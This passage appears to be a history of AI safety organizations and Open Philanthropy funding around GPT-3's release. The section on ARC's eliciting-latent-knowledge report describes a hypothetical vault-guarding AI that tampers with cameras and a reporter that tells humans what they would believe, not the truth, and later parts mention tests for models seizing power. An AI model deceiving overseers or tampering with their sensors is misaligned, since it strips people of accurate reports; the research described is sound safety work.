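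Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, defended its choice of problem. He argued that any ambitious project that fails looks doomed in hindsight, and that people had advised him against many of his own most successful projects. He thought Redwood's mistake was in how it carried out the work, and that it should have realized much sooner that its methods were not working.

Thomas accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that Redwood produced too little and said its biggest error had been growing too fast, before it knew what kind of research it wanted to do. Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra had warned him about this several times. He denied that the team had been unaware of earlier research on adversarial attacks, saying it had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before starting. He considered causal scrubbing more important than the interpretability paper that the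 critics liked best.

Redwood shrank, moved away from interpretability, and later became better known for research on using powerful AI systems safely even when their developers cannot trust them.

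## The Alignment Research Center

Redwood's first project tested an idea that Paul Christiano, a member of its board, had proposed. Christiano, who was mainly a theorist, announced his own nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), in April 2021. Of the organizations founded that year, ARC has the weakest connection to GPT-3, even though Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI.

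### Why Christiano left OpenAI

Christiano wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center* (27 April 2021) that he was working full-time on ARC, a new nonprofit that would focus on alignment. He had left OpenAI at the end of January and was ARC's only researcher. He hoped to build a small team of theorists and saw a good chance of finding large improvements that leading AI companies would adopt within a few years. The announcement did not mention GPT-3, scaling or any disagreement at OpenAI.

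Later that week Christiano spent two days answering questions online in *AMA*, where someone asked why he and several colleagues had left OpenAI at about the same time. He replied that he had left mainly to do more theory and conceptual work on alignment. He had generally expected to return to such work eventually, and did not think OpenAI was the best place for it. He would probably have left sooner, but Geoffrey Irving, who had helped devise the debate method, had left and Christiano had to manage the alignment team.

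He also said it was "definitely not a complete coincidence" that he left around the same time as the others, several of whom were founding Anthropic. Many of the people he used to talk to at OpenAI had gone, so he had less to gain by staying and more to gain from conversations outside. The departures had also shaken up OpenAI's safety work, and he thought it was a good time to change who ran his team, though he admitted this might have been a rationalization.

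Christiano left OpenAI because he wanted to do theory, and the other departures help explain why he left in January 2021. If GPT-3 influenced him at all, it was mainly through those departures. It probably hastened the founding of Anthropic, which took away some of his colleagues and made OpenAI a less useful place for him. But he had wanted to return to theory before any of this happened, and he probably would have done so without GPT-3, though ARC might have started at a different time.

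Christiano had just left his employer and had reasons to be tactful, and he declined to speak for the others. But he encouraged people to apply to his old team, by then led by Jan Leike. He thought alignment might fail simply because companies did a poor job under pressure, and that the best protection was teams with practice on the best current models. ARC's later work also fits his explanation for leaving. In 2026 the center still describes its work as theoretical research, now on formal explanations of how neural networks produce their behavior.

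### What he thought of GPT-3

Christiano did not seem alarmed by GPT-3 in his answers that week. One questioner asked whether a much larger successor, combined with other techniques, could lead to transformative AI. Christiano replied that GPT-3 still had plenty to learn from text, since its loss was falling smoothly with scale. But he guessed that a model a billion times bigger would have mostly unpredictable noise left to learn and would be very expensive to train. He thought that approach might work, but that developers would find a smarter way first.

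His median date for transformative AI, meaning a world economy that doubles every four years, was 2065, and he gave it perhaps a 25% chance by 2040. His median was about 15 years later than the one in Ajeya Cotra's draft report. In December 2021 he told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that within ten years there was a 5% or 10% chance that AI could do most human work much faster than people, and within forty years about a 50% chance.

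He did accept much of the argument for scaling. He thought it more likely than not that training networks on demanding tasks would eventually reach human level, with new ideas mainly reducing the compute required. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at 70% if all computers suddenly became a trillion times faster. He warned that he had made up many of these numbers on the spot, but they suggest he thought there were probably decades left to do theory.

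### The diamond in the vault

ARC published its first major report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in December 2021. The report examines how to train an AI to tell people what it knows when they cannot check the answer. Mark Xu had joined ARC as a researcher, while Cotra still worked at Open Philanthropy.

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has a camera and many locks, traps and other devices, which are too complicated for the owner to operate. The AI has two main parts. A predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show afterward. A search program runs many sequences through the predictor and picks one whose forecast video people would rate highly.

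This works as long as a good video means a safe diamond. But the search may find a sequence that lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or that feeds the camera a false picture, and the video will look just as good. More cameras would help only until the AI found plans that fooled all of them. The owner could send someone to look inside, but a capable enough system might stop the visitor and forge the visitor's report.

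To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must have represented the swap in some way. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. If the owner could get the AI to say truthfully whether the diamond was still on the pedestal, they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

The obvious solution is to attach a second output, the reporter, to the predictor's internal calculations and train it to answer questions. People would supply the answers in simple cases where they were sure what had happened, and hope that the reporter stayed honest in the hard ones. Unfortunately, at least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in training:

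- A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms and answers from that.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as the answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people understand what is going on, so they have the same training loss. They disagree when the video fools people, which is when the owner most needs the truth. Mistakes in the training answers would make things worse by causing training to favor the simulator. If people got one answer in a hundred wrong, the direct translator would match 99% of their answers and the human simulator all of them.

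Translation would be easy if the predictor kept track of what is at every point in space. A short program could look up the diamond's coordinates and report whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. But a predictor trained only to forecast well might use concepts that no human has, and nobody would know how to write the translation or recognize a correct one.

### Proposals and counterexamples

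Christiano and colleagues treated the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker then describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which that training could produce a human simulator or some other dishonest reporter. To keep the game simple, they usually assumed both the AI and the human reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables that influence one another with stated probabilities.

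In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to deceive other people, and then supply the true answers. If the camera has a hundred security flaws that a person could think of, the operator might exploit number 9 while an observer checks numbers 12, 90 and 17 and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observer then gives wrong answers in training and is penalized. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a human who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter answers every training question correctly but still misses any trick beyond human understanding.

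The builder can also penalize reporters that use a lot of computation, in the hope that simulating a person takes more of it than telling the truth. The breaker then imagines a predictor so large that translating from it takes more computation than simulating a person. Or the builder can ask many related questions and penalize contradictions, because false answers are hard to keep consistent. The breaker replies that the false answers only have to pass the checks that humans can apply, however large the predictor is. Christiano and colleagues called this last reply "very far from watertight" and thought some consistency check might still favor honesty.

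Each of their proposals failed on at least one counterexample. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

ARC's researchers insisted on the worst case because they feared that a method that worked on human-level AI might fail soon afterward, with too little time to find another. They reported that many machine learning researchers were skeptical of such theory because it gives researchers no way to tell when an idea is wrong. They replied that a counterexample shows that an idea is wrong, and that they could try many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. This is a fair reply about speed, but it does not show that the problem will arise in practice. Honesty on easy questions may carry over to hard ones, in which case the counterexamples used to reject proposed methods describe situations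 that never occur.

Christiano and colleagues noted that the problem applies to almost any system that acquires knowledge through gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. Their main example is a system that forecasts video and plans actions, neither of which GPT-3 did. They said they preferred theory partly because existing models were weak, and the failures that worried them were hard to produce in any model of 2021. A similar worry had led Anthropic's founders to conclude that they should build larger models.

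Christiano already took neural networks seriously before GPT-3. He told his questioners that his most important research mistake had been giving up on machine learning approaches to alignment between 2012 and 2014. By the time GPT-3 came out, he had spent years at OpenAI using human feedback to train neural networks.

In a follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center looked for ways to tell when a model predicts that a diamond will look safe because someone will tamper with the cameras. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced 12 datasets and a set of language models fine-tuned to make systematic errors, so that researchers could look for signs of the truth in a model's internal activity when its answers were wrong. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl and colleagues (2026) proved that no training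 method based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. The theorem does not rule out methods that examine the model's internals or methods that usually work but offer no guarantee.

### The contest and the early budget

In early 2022, ARC invited the public to propose strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for a strategy that handled all the known counterexamples, even if a new one would defeat it, and up to $50,000 for a particularly promising idea. ARC already suspected that better training data would not be enough and that a solution would have to depend on the model's internal structure.

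Holden Karnofsky, who sat on the boards of ARC and Redwood, encouraged people to enter in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. He wrote that ARC still consisted of Christiano and Xu, and that the contest was mostly meant to find people they might hire. He expected most entrants to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. He also thought that AI safety had plenty of money and willing people but too few well-defined problems for them to work on, and that theoretical work like ARC's might supply some.

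*ELK First Round Contest Winners* records 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in prizes. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned another $15,000, but his board seat made him ineligible. According to LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field publishes, ARC had received 197 entries and paid 32 winners a total of $274,000 by the end of the contest.

This was slightly more than ARC had received from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* puts that support at just over $260,000 as of July 2022, less than 3% of what Open Philanthropy had given Redwood in 2021. ARC's theorists did not need to train large models or pay contractors to label text.

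ARC also received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation in 2022. After FTX went bankrupt that November, ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) announced that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that ARC would return it. ARC called the decision easy because it had not spent most of the grant and had other supporters willing to replace it. By 2024, ARC had returned the money to the bankruptcy estate, minus legal and administrative expenses. The offers to replace the grant suggest that ARC's budget was small because theoretical research cost little, rather than because donors doubted Christiano.

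### The evaluations project that became METR

One part of ARC's work depended on rapid progress in language models. In 2022 ARC hired Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI alignment researcher, to explore how outsiders might test the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. According to METR's account, excerpted in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*, ARC was a small theory organization that incubated the project while Christiano stayed focused on theory.

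In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Barnes explained that her team was mainly concerned with models that might try to seize power on their own. She wanted someone to check for this before a company gave a model internet access or released it to the public. The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 and also tested Anthropic's Claude.

Such tests would have been of little use on GPT-2 and not much more on GPT-3, whose longer texts drifted off topic and contradicted themselves. No one needs to ask whether a model could escape control until it can pursue a goal through many steps. Barnes's project therefore owed more to later models, and to the expectation that they would keep improving, than to GPT-3. It also needed companies willing to let outsiders test unreleased models.

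An early METR project page describes the work as experimental and "largely siloed" from the rest of ARC, with Christiano and Karnofsky as advisers. The team had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative and was unsure whether it would set safety standards. In September 2023 it announced that it would leave ARC. It took the name METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, that December.

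## EleutherAI, Conjecture and the smaller groups founded before ChatGPT

EleutherAI's founders came together in July 2020 to build a copy of GPT-3 that anyone could download. The group therefore owed more to GPT-3 than ARC did, which Paul Christiano would probably have started anyway. Two of EleutherAI's founders later started Conjecture, an alignment company in London. MATS, the Fund for Alignment Research, the Center for AI Safety and Epoch AI also date from 2021 and 2022, and some are more closely linked to GPT-3 than others.

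### A GPT-3 for everyone

Connor Leahy had tried to reproduce GPT-2 in 2019, and still had free access to TPUs, Google's AI chips, from that attempt. In mid-2020 he saw a paper that made training much larger models look almost feasible, and suggested the idea on a Discord chat server. He, Sid Black and Leo Gao soon opened their own server. EleutherAI's history of its first year attributes the project to "a few bored nerds" who did not expect to get far and had little else to do during the pandemic.

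According to the same history, safety research was always a primary motivation. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Stella Biderman, who later became the group's executive director, told US senators that the founders also thought technologies like GPT-3 were the future of AI and that OpenAI was holding back innovation and research by not releasing the model. A loose group of volunteers could easily have had all these motives. Leahy, at least, had thought about safety before GPT-3, since people from MIRI had persuaded him not to release his version of GPT-2.

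OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training text, so the volunteers collected their own. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) described about 886 gigabytes of mostly English text from 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, court opinions, film subtitles and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. One source was a large collection of books from a private file-sharing site that had no permission to post them. The team argued that American copyright law allowed this use.

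To test the collection, the team trained three identical models with 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 gigabytes from a different source. On unseen text from the Pile, the model trained on the Pile had an error of 0.94 bits per byte, compared with 1.13 for the one trained on raw web pages and 1.33 for the one trained on filtered web pages. This comparison favors the Pile, because the test text came from the same 22 sources. On the last-word test where GPT-3 had scored 86.4%, the Pile model and the filtered-web model scored nearly the same, at 50.1% and 49.7%.

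Gao and colleagues also measured OpenAI's own models on the Pile. A byte of this text corresponds to about 0.293 tokens, so the conversion from the usual loss is:

bits per byte = 0.293 × loss / ln 2

The largest GPT-2 scored 1.05 bits per byte and GPT-3 scored 0.72, which correspond to losses of about 2.47 and 1.70 per token. GPT-3's loss was 31% lower, close to the 30% that Kaplan and colleagues' formula predicts from the number of parameters. The match is partly luck, because OpenAI trained the two models on different text. But people outside the company now had their own evidence that the gains from scale extended to text OpenAI had not chosen.

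| Release | Date | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion |

In January 2021 CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, promised EleutherAI's volunteers enough chips to train a model the size of GPT-3. In return, it asked them to thank it publicly, make a smaller version that was easier to run, and release the model for free. The volunteers considered the GPT-Neo models practice and left them in storage for months, then were surprised by how many people wanted them. GPT-J performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

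A worldwide chip shortage kept EleutherAI from reaching 175 billion parameters. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) reported in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that they trained their largest model, a 20-billion-parameter one, on 96 chips for 1,830 hours, or about 11 weeks. The model processed about 470 billion tokens, which took about 5.7 × 10²² operations by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than a fifth of GPT-3's compute. The team kept training because the loss was still falling, and ended up with about 24 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

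EleutherAI believed GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest model of its kind whose parameters anyone could download. It did better than a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta on 22 of 32 tests and worse on four. It also gained about three times as much from five examples in the prompt. The team could not afford to run the five-example tests on GPT-3 because OpenAI charged for using it.

### Would open models help safety?

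By mid-2021 EleutherAI had published a defense of its plans, written by Leahy according to InfoQ (2021). The group argued, as Anthropic's founders did, that some safety research requires large models, and added that outside researchers needed access to the parameters. It reasoned that models of GPT-3's size seemed safe enough to study, since GPT-3 had been in use without catastrophe, and that researchers could use the time before more dangerous models arrived.

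The group also claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI published the paper. "The only secret was that it was possible," the group wrote. Any rich company could then copy the method, and several already had. On fake news, the group compared language models to Photoshop and argued that society should develop defenses against misuse rather than restrict the tool. But it would not have released a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

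At EleutherAI, Gao and colleagues accepted that the Pile could bring powerful AI sooner. Black and colleagues thought GPT-NeoX-20B would have little effect on the pace of AI progress because the most aggressive companies already had better models. They expected most of the benefit to go to people with less money and equipment, including researchers in alignment and ethics.

But a free model also helps fraudsters and new AI companies that are short of money and equipment, just as it helps safety researchers, and nobody can recall it once people have copies. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were weak enough that the direct harm was probably small, but EleutherAI was also training engineers and setting an example for others.

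EleutherAI now lists the image generator Stable Diffusion among the projects its members helped start or contributed to. Stability AI, which released it, reportedly recruited much of its first team from EleutherAI's server. According to critics of Leahy's later work, Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, had privately warned him that an open-source collective would be hard to control.

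There were benefits too. Redwood used GPT-Neo for its first project, and university researchers used GPT-J to study how a model stores facts and how to edit them. EleutherAI also drew people into AI safety. Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer, wrote in 2021 that he had joined out of interest in reproducing GPT-3 and had begun to focus on AI safety for the first time. Leahy said in 2022 that five core members had changed jobs because of EleutherAI, and that four of them had gone into alignment. This is a small group and Leahy's own count, but the path from GPT-3 to safety work is more direct here than at most organizations of this period.

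Leahy conceded that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake, though he did not think it was. EleutherAI became a nonprofit research institute in 2023. Its current work includes trying to build safeguards that remain effective after someone downloads and retrains an open model, which would answer part of the objection to releasing such models.

### Conjecture and five-year timelines

Leahy found it hard to run a research program with volunteers. They enjoyed new ideas but often neglected dull work such as fixing bugs and collecting data, especially once pandemic restrictions eased. In late 2021 Nat Friedman, then chief executive of the software site GitHub, offered to help EleutherAI. He met Leahy for coffee in Germany and asked if he had thought of starting a company.

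Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour, who had run a cryptocurrency software firm, founded Conjecture around that time and announced it on 8 April 2022. Most of the early staff came from EleutherAI. Its investors included Friedman, the Collison brothers of the payments company Stripe, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX (Conjecture, 2022). The company raised about $10 million that year.

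Conjecture wrote in its founding statement that "we default to short timelines, generally subscribe to the scaling hypothesis", and that the first artificial general intelligence would probably use existing kinds of neural networks and training methods. Leahy said in an interview that he knew of no other organization that fully acted on the possibility of having only five years. He thought even a 30% chance of this justified starting work that nobody would do if they expected to have 15 years. A year earlier, Christiano's median date for transformative AI had been 2065.

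Short timelines also affected how the founders raised money. In a public Q&A that weekend, Conjecture explained that it had wanted at least $10 million quickly, while charitable funders in effective altruism mostly gave smaller grants with more conditions. The FTX Future Fund did not yet exist when the founders were raising money. Venture capitalists asked for less and let them keep control. The founders hoped that within five years they could turn a billion dollars into many research teams of three to ten people, each trying a different approach to alignment.

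One questioner asked the founders why they had not joined an existing safety group. They answered that they had their own research agenda and could not expect an employer to give them a team for it. They also wanted to train models of different sizes to see how alignment methods changed with scale, whereas they understood that Redwood used only models others had trained. The founders' plans included interpretability, theory and a program for independent researchers.

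Others worried that a company with "artificial general intelligence" on its website would add to the race to build it. The founders admitted the wording was overzealous and promised to change it. They planned to sell business software built on models no more capable than the best existing ones, which they thought would earn money without advancing the state of the art. But they acknowledged they had no reliable way to prove to other companies that they would stay out of the race.

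Conjecture kept its research private by default, a change for people known for giving models away. Leahy denied that he had changed his mind about openness. He said EleutherAI had always decided case by case what to release, and had kept two advances quiet for a while, including the idea of prompting a model to reason step by step. At Conjecture, he worried that work meant to make a model safer might reveal a simple way to make it much more powerful.

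The outside critics who had reviewed Redwood published a harsher review of Conjecture in 2023. They thought its research was poor, often resting on a few selected examples, and that it had grown to at least 22 people before finding a promising direction. By the time the review appeared, the company had dropped much of its original agenda, and many of its interpretability researchers had left. These problems are weak evidence about whether the founders were right to act on short timelines, but hurrying may have encouraged them to hire before they had results.

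GPT-3 influenced Conjecture more than it influenced Redwood or ARC. It led to EleutherAI, where Leahy and Black learned to train large models and met most of Conjecture's early staff. It also gave investors reason to believe that an alignment company could sell something. Leahy thought GPT-3 had already made many more useful products possible than anyone had built.

### MATS, FAR, the Center for AI Safety and Epoch AI

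*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) dates MATS to 2021 and the other three groups to 2022. These dates are approximate. The same list puts METR in 2023, although its work began in 2022.

MATS, a training program that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, grew out of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group concerned with threats to human survival. The name originally stood for Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars. Judging by its name and purpose, the program was more likely a response to the shortage of trained people that Redwood's founders described than a reaction to one language model. Open Philanthropy was an early funder, and Conjecture later helped run the program's finances in London.

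Adam Gleave and Ethan Perez were among the founders of the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR), now called FAR.AI. It hired engineers and other staff to help safety researchers, many of them at universities, with their projects. Open Philanthropy provided some of its first funding, for research on misaligned language models. FAR's early work is therefore a clear example of the field's turn toward language models, though by then researchers could study several besides GPT-3.

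Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety with Oliver Zhang to do research, bring more people into the field and argue publicly for taking AI risks seriously. Open Philanthropy and FTX's charitable arm gave it money in 2022. Hendrycks had led the work to create the MMLU exam questions and tested GPT-3 on them in 2020. He had worked on making neural networks more reliable before GPT-3, so the model may have influenced what he studied without being the reason he cared about safety.

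Of these groups, Epoch AI has the closest connection to scaling, because it studies scaling. Jaime Sevilla and several collaborators had been recording how much compute and data AI developers used and how many parameters their models had. They turned the project into an organization in 2022 with support from Open Philanthropy. They wanted better forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive, and Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report had shown how much such forecasts depended on trends in compute.

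## Open Philanthropy's AI grants, 2019 to 2022

Open Philanthropy gave early money to Redwood, ARC, MATS, FAR, the Center for AI Safety and Epoch AI. It had been funding work on AI risk for about five years when GPT-3 came out, so its grants are a good record of whether money for the field grew before or after the model's release. Its AI spending fell by more than three-quarters in 2020 and then rose more than fivefold in 2021, but both changes were mostly due to three grants to a single policy center.

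### The yearly totals

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, makes most of its grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Its *Grants Database* lists each grant's recipient, topic, month and amount. The table below totals the grants under "potential risks from advanced AI" by year of award, in millions of dollars. The technical column covers research on making AI systems safe, along with training, equipment and offices for the people doing it.

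| Year | All AI grants | Georgetown policy center | Other policy and forecasting | Technical safety | Technical safety, spread over each grant's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 63 | 55 | under 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2020 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 11 |
| 2021 | 78 | 47 | 4 | 27 | 20 |
| 2022 | 74 | 0 | 27 | 47 | 39 |

These totals could be off by a few million dollars, because titles and short descriptions don't always make clear whether a grant is technical, and Open Philanthropy sometimes revises amounts years later. Open Philanthropy at one point listed $15.7 million for its largest set of alignment grants in 2022, while Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives $16.6 million after an update in May 2025.

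The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy center at Georgetown University, studies AI and national security and advises the American government. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million over five years, and in 2021 it added $47 million in two grants. CSET may well have been a good investment, but its grants are weak evidence of demand for alignment research, and the first came 16 months before the GPT-3 paper.

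In 2022 the largest item outside technical safety was $13.3 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for research on trends in AI and computing and their effects. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, received $4.8 million.

The table also omits some money that helped the field. Open Philanthropy listed grants for building the effective altruism community under a separate heading, and in 2022 it paid for projects such as student groups, scholarships and a coworking space near Harvard. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and other subjects, received $2 million that year. Some participants went on to do technical work, but there is no sensible way to divide those grants by subject after the fact.

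### Grants that last for years

With policy grants removed, the yearly totals still don't show when the money is spent. The database records the full amount of a grant in the month Open Philanthropy awards it, even if the recipient will spend it over several years. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* attributes the large swings in the yearly totals to this practice, and gives the example of a grant of about $11 million to CHAI, the Berkeley center, in 2021. That grant covers five years, so it amounts to a little over $2 million a year, but it makes up about 40% of all the technical funding recorded for 2021.

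Many of Open Philanthropy's grants covered several years. It awarded its 2022 doctoral fellows $1.84 million over five years. In December 2019 it gave Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley $1.1 million over three years, according to *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, an entry in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk.

The last column of the table spreads each technical grant over its term. The first twelve months of funding count toward the year of the award, the next twelve toward the following year, and so on. Redwood's August 2022 grant of $10.7 million was for 18 months, so two-thirds of it counts toward 2022 and one-third toward 2023. Grants with no stated term count in full toward the year of the award. Earlier grants that were still running add about $4 million to 2019 and a little under $3 million to 2020.

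Spreading the grants lowers the figures for the later years more than those for the earlier ones, but technical funding still roughly quintuples from 2019 to 2022. It grows by less than half in 2020 and then almost doubles in each of the next two years.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The column excludes this grant because its main purpose was to give Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI. Counting it as technical safety would add $10 million to 2019. The small increase in 2020 would then become a fall, and all the growth would come in 2021 and 2022.

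### Two published analyses

In *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (July 2022), the analyst Vasco Grilo converted 107 AI grants from the database to 2020 dollars and fitted a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021. The line rises by about $9 million a year and, extended with some allowance for inflation, reaches $105 million in 2025 and $170 million in 2030.

The fit is weak. The line accounts for about 42% of the variation between years. If there were no trend, chance would produce a slope at least this far from zero about 11% of the time. With a standard error of $4.9 million and only seven data points, the 90% confidence interval for the slope runs from slightly below zero to about $19 million a year.

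Grilo's line also treats all AI grants alike. In the three highest years of the series, more than half the money went to a single recipient, OpenAI in 2017 and CSET in 2019 and 2021. The slope therefore depends heavily on when Open Philanthropy made a few very large grants. The line's early projections were also too high. It implied more than $75 million for 2023, while *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending that year at about $46 million.

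*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a second analysis, covers only technical work. 22tom (2024), a pseudonymous forum writer, categorized the grants mostly by their names and found that technical funding peaked in 2022. Excluding tests of AI systems' abilities, 22tom's totals were $62 million for 2022, $43 million for 2023 and a projected $11 million for 2024.

The 2022 figure is $15 million higher than the one in the table above. MIT's grant and the money for the forecasting groups Epoch AI and AI Impacts would account for almost all of the difference, so 22tom probably counted them as technical. Part of the later fall reflects when grants were recorded, because at least $12 million of the technical money awarded in 2022 was meant for 2023, and recipients who already had it did not need new grants. Tests of AI abilities made up 68% of the $28 million that 22tom counted as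 technical in 2024, so excluding them greatly lowers that year's figure.

Ajeya Cotra, who took over Open Philanthropy's technical grants in late 2022, later gave a much lower estimate for that year, about $25 million. Her figure is close to the combined cost of Redwood's grant and the deep learning projects, so she may have left out training programs and grants that other teams made. But she also said technical giving was considerably higher in 2022 and 2023 than in the several years before. All three ways of counting put 2022 well above the years around GPT-3's release.

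### What the funder said it was responding to

Karnofsky had made the case for spending on AI risk in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued that the field could productively absorb much more work than was being done, and that it already had technical problems worth studying. Open Philanthropy also hoped to increase the number of people in the field. A year later Dewey (2017), the program officer in charge of AI risk, told an effective altruism audience that the area was taking up a lot of senior staff time.

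The organization then spent years trying to estimate how soon transformative AI might come. By early 2020, before GPT-3, its researchers had narrowed their work on AI to whether there was a strong case that such systems could arrive within a couple of decades. They had three reports well under way. Karnofsky presented the results in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*. Joseph Carlsmith had estimated how much computing power it takes to match the human brain, and Cotra had used such estimates in her forecast. Tom Davidson had tried to forecast general AI from how long researchers had been working on it and how fast their resources were growing, deliberately ignoring most of what was known about the technology.

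Karnofsky's post does not mention GPT-3. This is only weak evidence that the model didn't matter to him, because the post covers every cause Open Philanthropy supported, from malaria to farm animals, and has only a couple of sentences on AI grants. The post does show that the research Open Philanthropy used to justify its interest in AI began before GPT-3.

In 2021 Karnofsky turned this research into a series of essays, "The Most Important Century", on his blog Cold Takes. Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* summarizes the argument. Advanced AI could greatly speed up science and technology and lead to a deeply unfamiliar future, which might make the 21st century the most important in human history. If so, a funder who cares about future generations should put a great deal into making the transition go well.

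The essays could have raised spending by persuading donors and recruits, but they don't show a sudden change in Karnofsky's own timelines. In 2016 he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. In the 2021 series he put the chance by 2036, the same date, at more than 10%. His publicly stated short-term estimate was roughly the same after five years of new evidence, including GPT-3.

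The next two annual posts put more weight on growth. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger reported that the organization had recommended more than $400 million in grants across all causes and hoped to double that in 2022. The AI grants they singled out included one to Redwood. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger (2023) explained that the number and size of good opportunities had been the main limit on longtermist spending, which funds projects intended to protect the distant future. By 2022 these fields had matured enough to absorb more. AI grants continued to grow that year even though Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value.

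### The 2021 request for alignment proposals

GPT-3's influence is clearest in *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, which Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy published on 28 October 2021. It invited anyone in universities, companies or independent research to propose alignment projects using deep learning (methods based on large neural networks).

A draft of Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* sets out Bergal and Beckstead's reasons for the call. Citing Cotra, Davidson and Karnofsky's essays, they thought it plausible that later this century AI would do the vast majority of productive work more cheaply than people. They feared that AI systems more capable than humans might acquire bad goals and take power, and that companies and armies might use such systems anyway because safer ones cost more or took longer to build.

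Open Philanthropy's grantmakers concentrated on systems that developers would build from large neural networks and train with human ratings. They worried that people might be unable to judge complicated behavior well enough to reward the right things. Like Hubinger and colleagues, they also worried that a system could do well in training and still learn the wrong goal.

The call asked for work in four areas:

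- measuring risks and forecasting how they will change as systems improve
- finding better ways to give human feedback on tasks that are hard to judge
- interpretability
- making AI systems truthful, so that they avoid false statements, and honest, so that they report what they believe

Bergal and Beckstead expected that people working on feedback and truthfulness might want to use language models. In the final call, Open Philanthropy pointed them to the free models GPT-2 and GPT-J and offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger models, which customers could by then fine-tune for a fee. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years, up from $750,000 in the draft. The draft encouraged applicants to use more computing power than academic grants usually cover.

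Open Philanthropy chose the winners in April 2022. Good Ventures names 24 lead researchers, nearly all of them at universities. Most worked in the two areas where Bergal and Beckstead had expected language models to be useful, with seven on human feedback and eight on truthful and honest AI. Another six worked on interpretability and two on measuring and forecasting risks. The recipients included established machine learning professors who could have worked on other subjects, so the program probably led to some alignment research that would not otherwise have happened.

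The call for proposals would have made sense without GPT-3, since image classifiers and game-playing systems are neural networks too. In early 2021 Open Philanthropy had made a group of grants for research on robustness to adversarial attacks, which often studied image classifiers. But a program on truthfulness needs systems that make statements, and by late 2021 researchers had several to choose from. GPT-3 and its imitators thus changed what Open Philanthropy could fund, even though Bergal and Beckstead based their case for alignment work on older arguments.

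### The grantmakers

Hardly anyone at Open Philanthropy worked full time on technical AI grants. Daniel Dewey ran the program at first, and Catherine Olsson joined around 2019. By 2020 or 2021, Beckstead managed them both, and Bergal helped half time. Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead all left in 2021. Olsson went to Anthropic, where she led the research on induction heads, and Beckstead went on to run the FTX Future Fund. Dewey became a grantee, and Open Philanthropy later gave him $175,000 to continue a website explaining AI risk and to develop proposals for safety experiments.

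For more than a year afterward, nobody was clearly in charge. Karnofsky handled the larger grants, including Redwood's, and Bergal handled the smaller ones and the call for proposals. Cotra began making grants in the autumn of 2022 and was soon doing so full time. She spent her first months mostly on researchers who had lost funding when FTX collapsed, and she was the only person on her team until late 2023.

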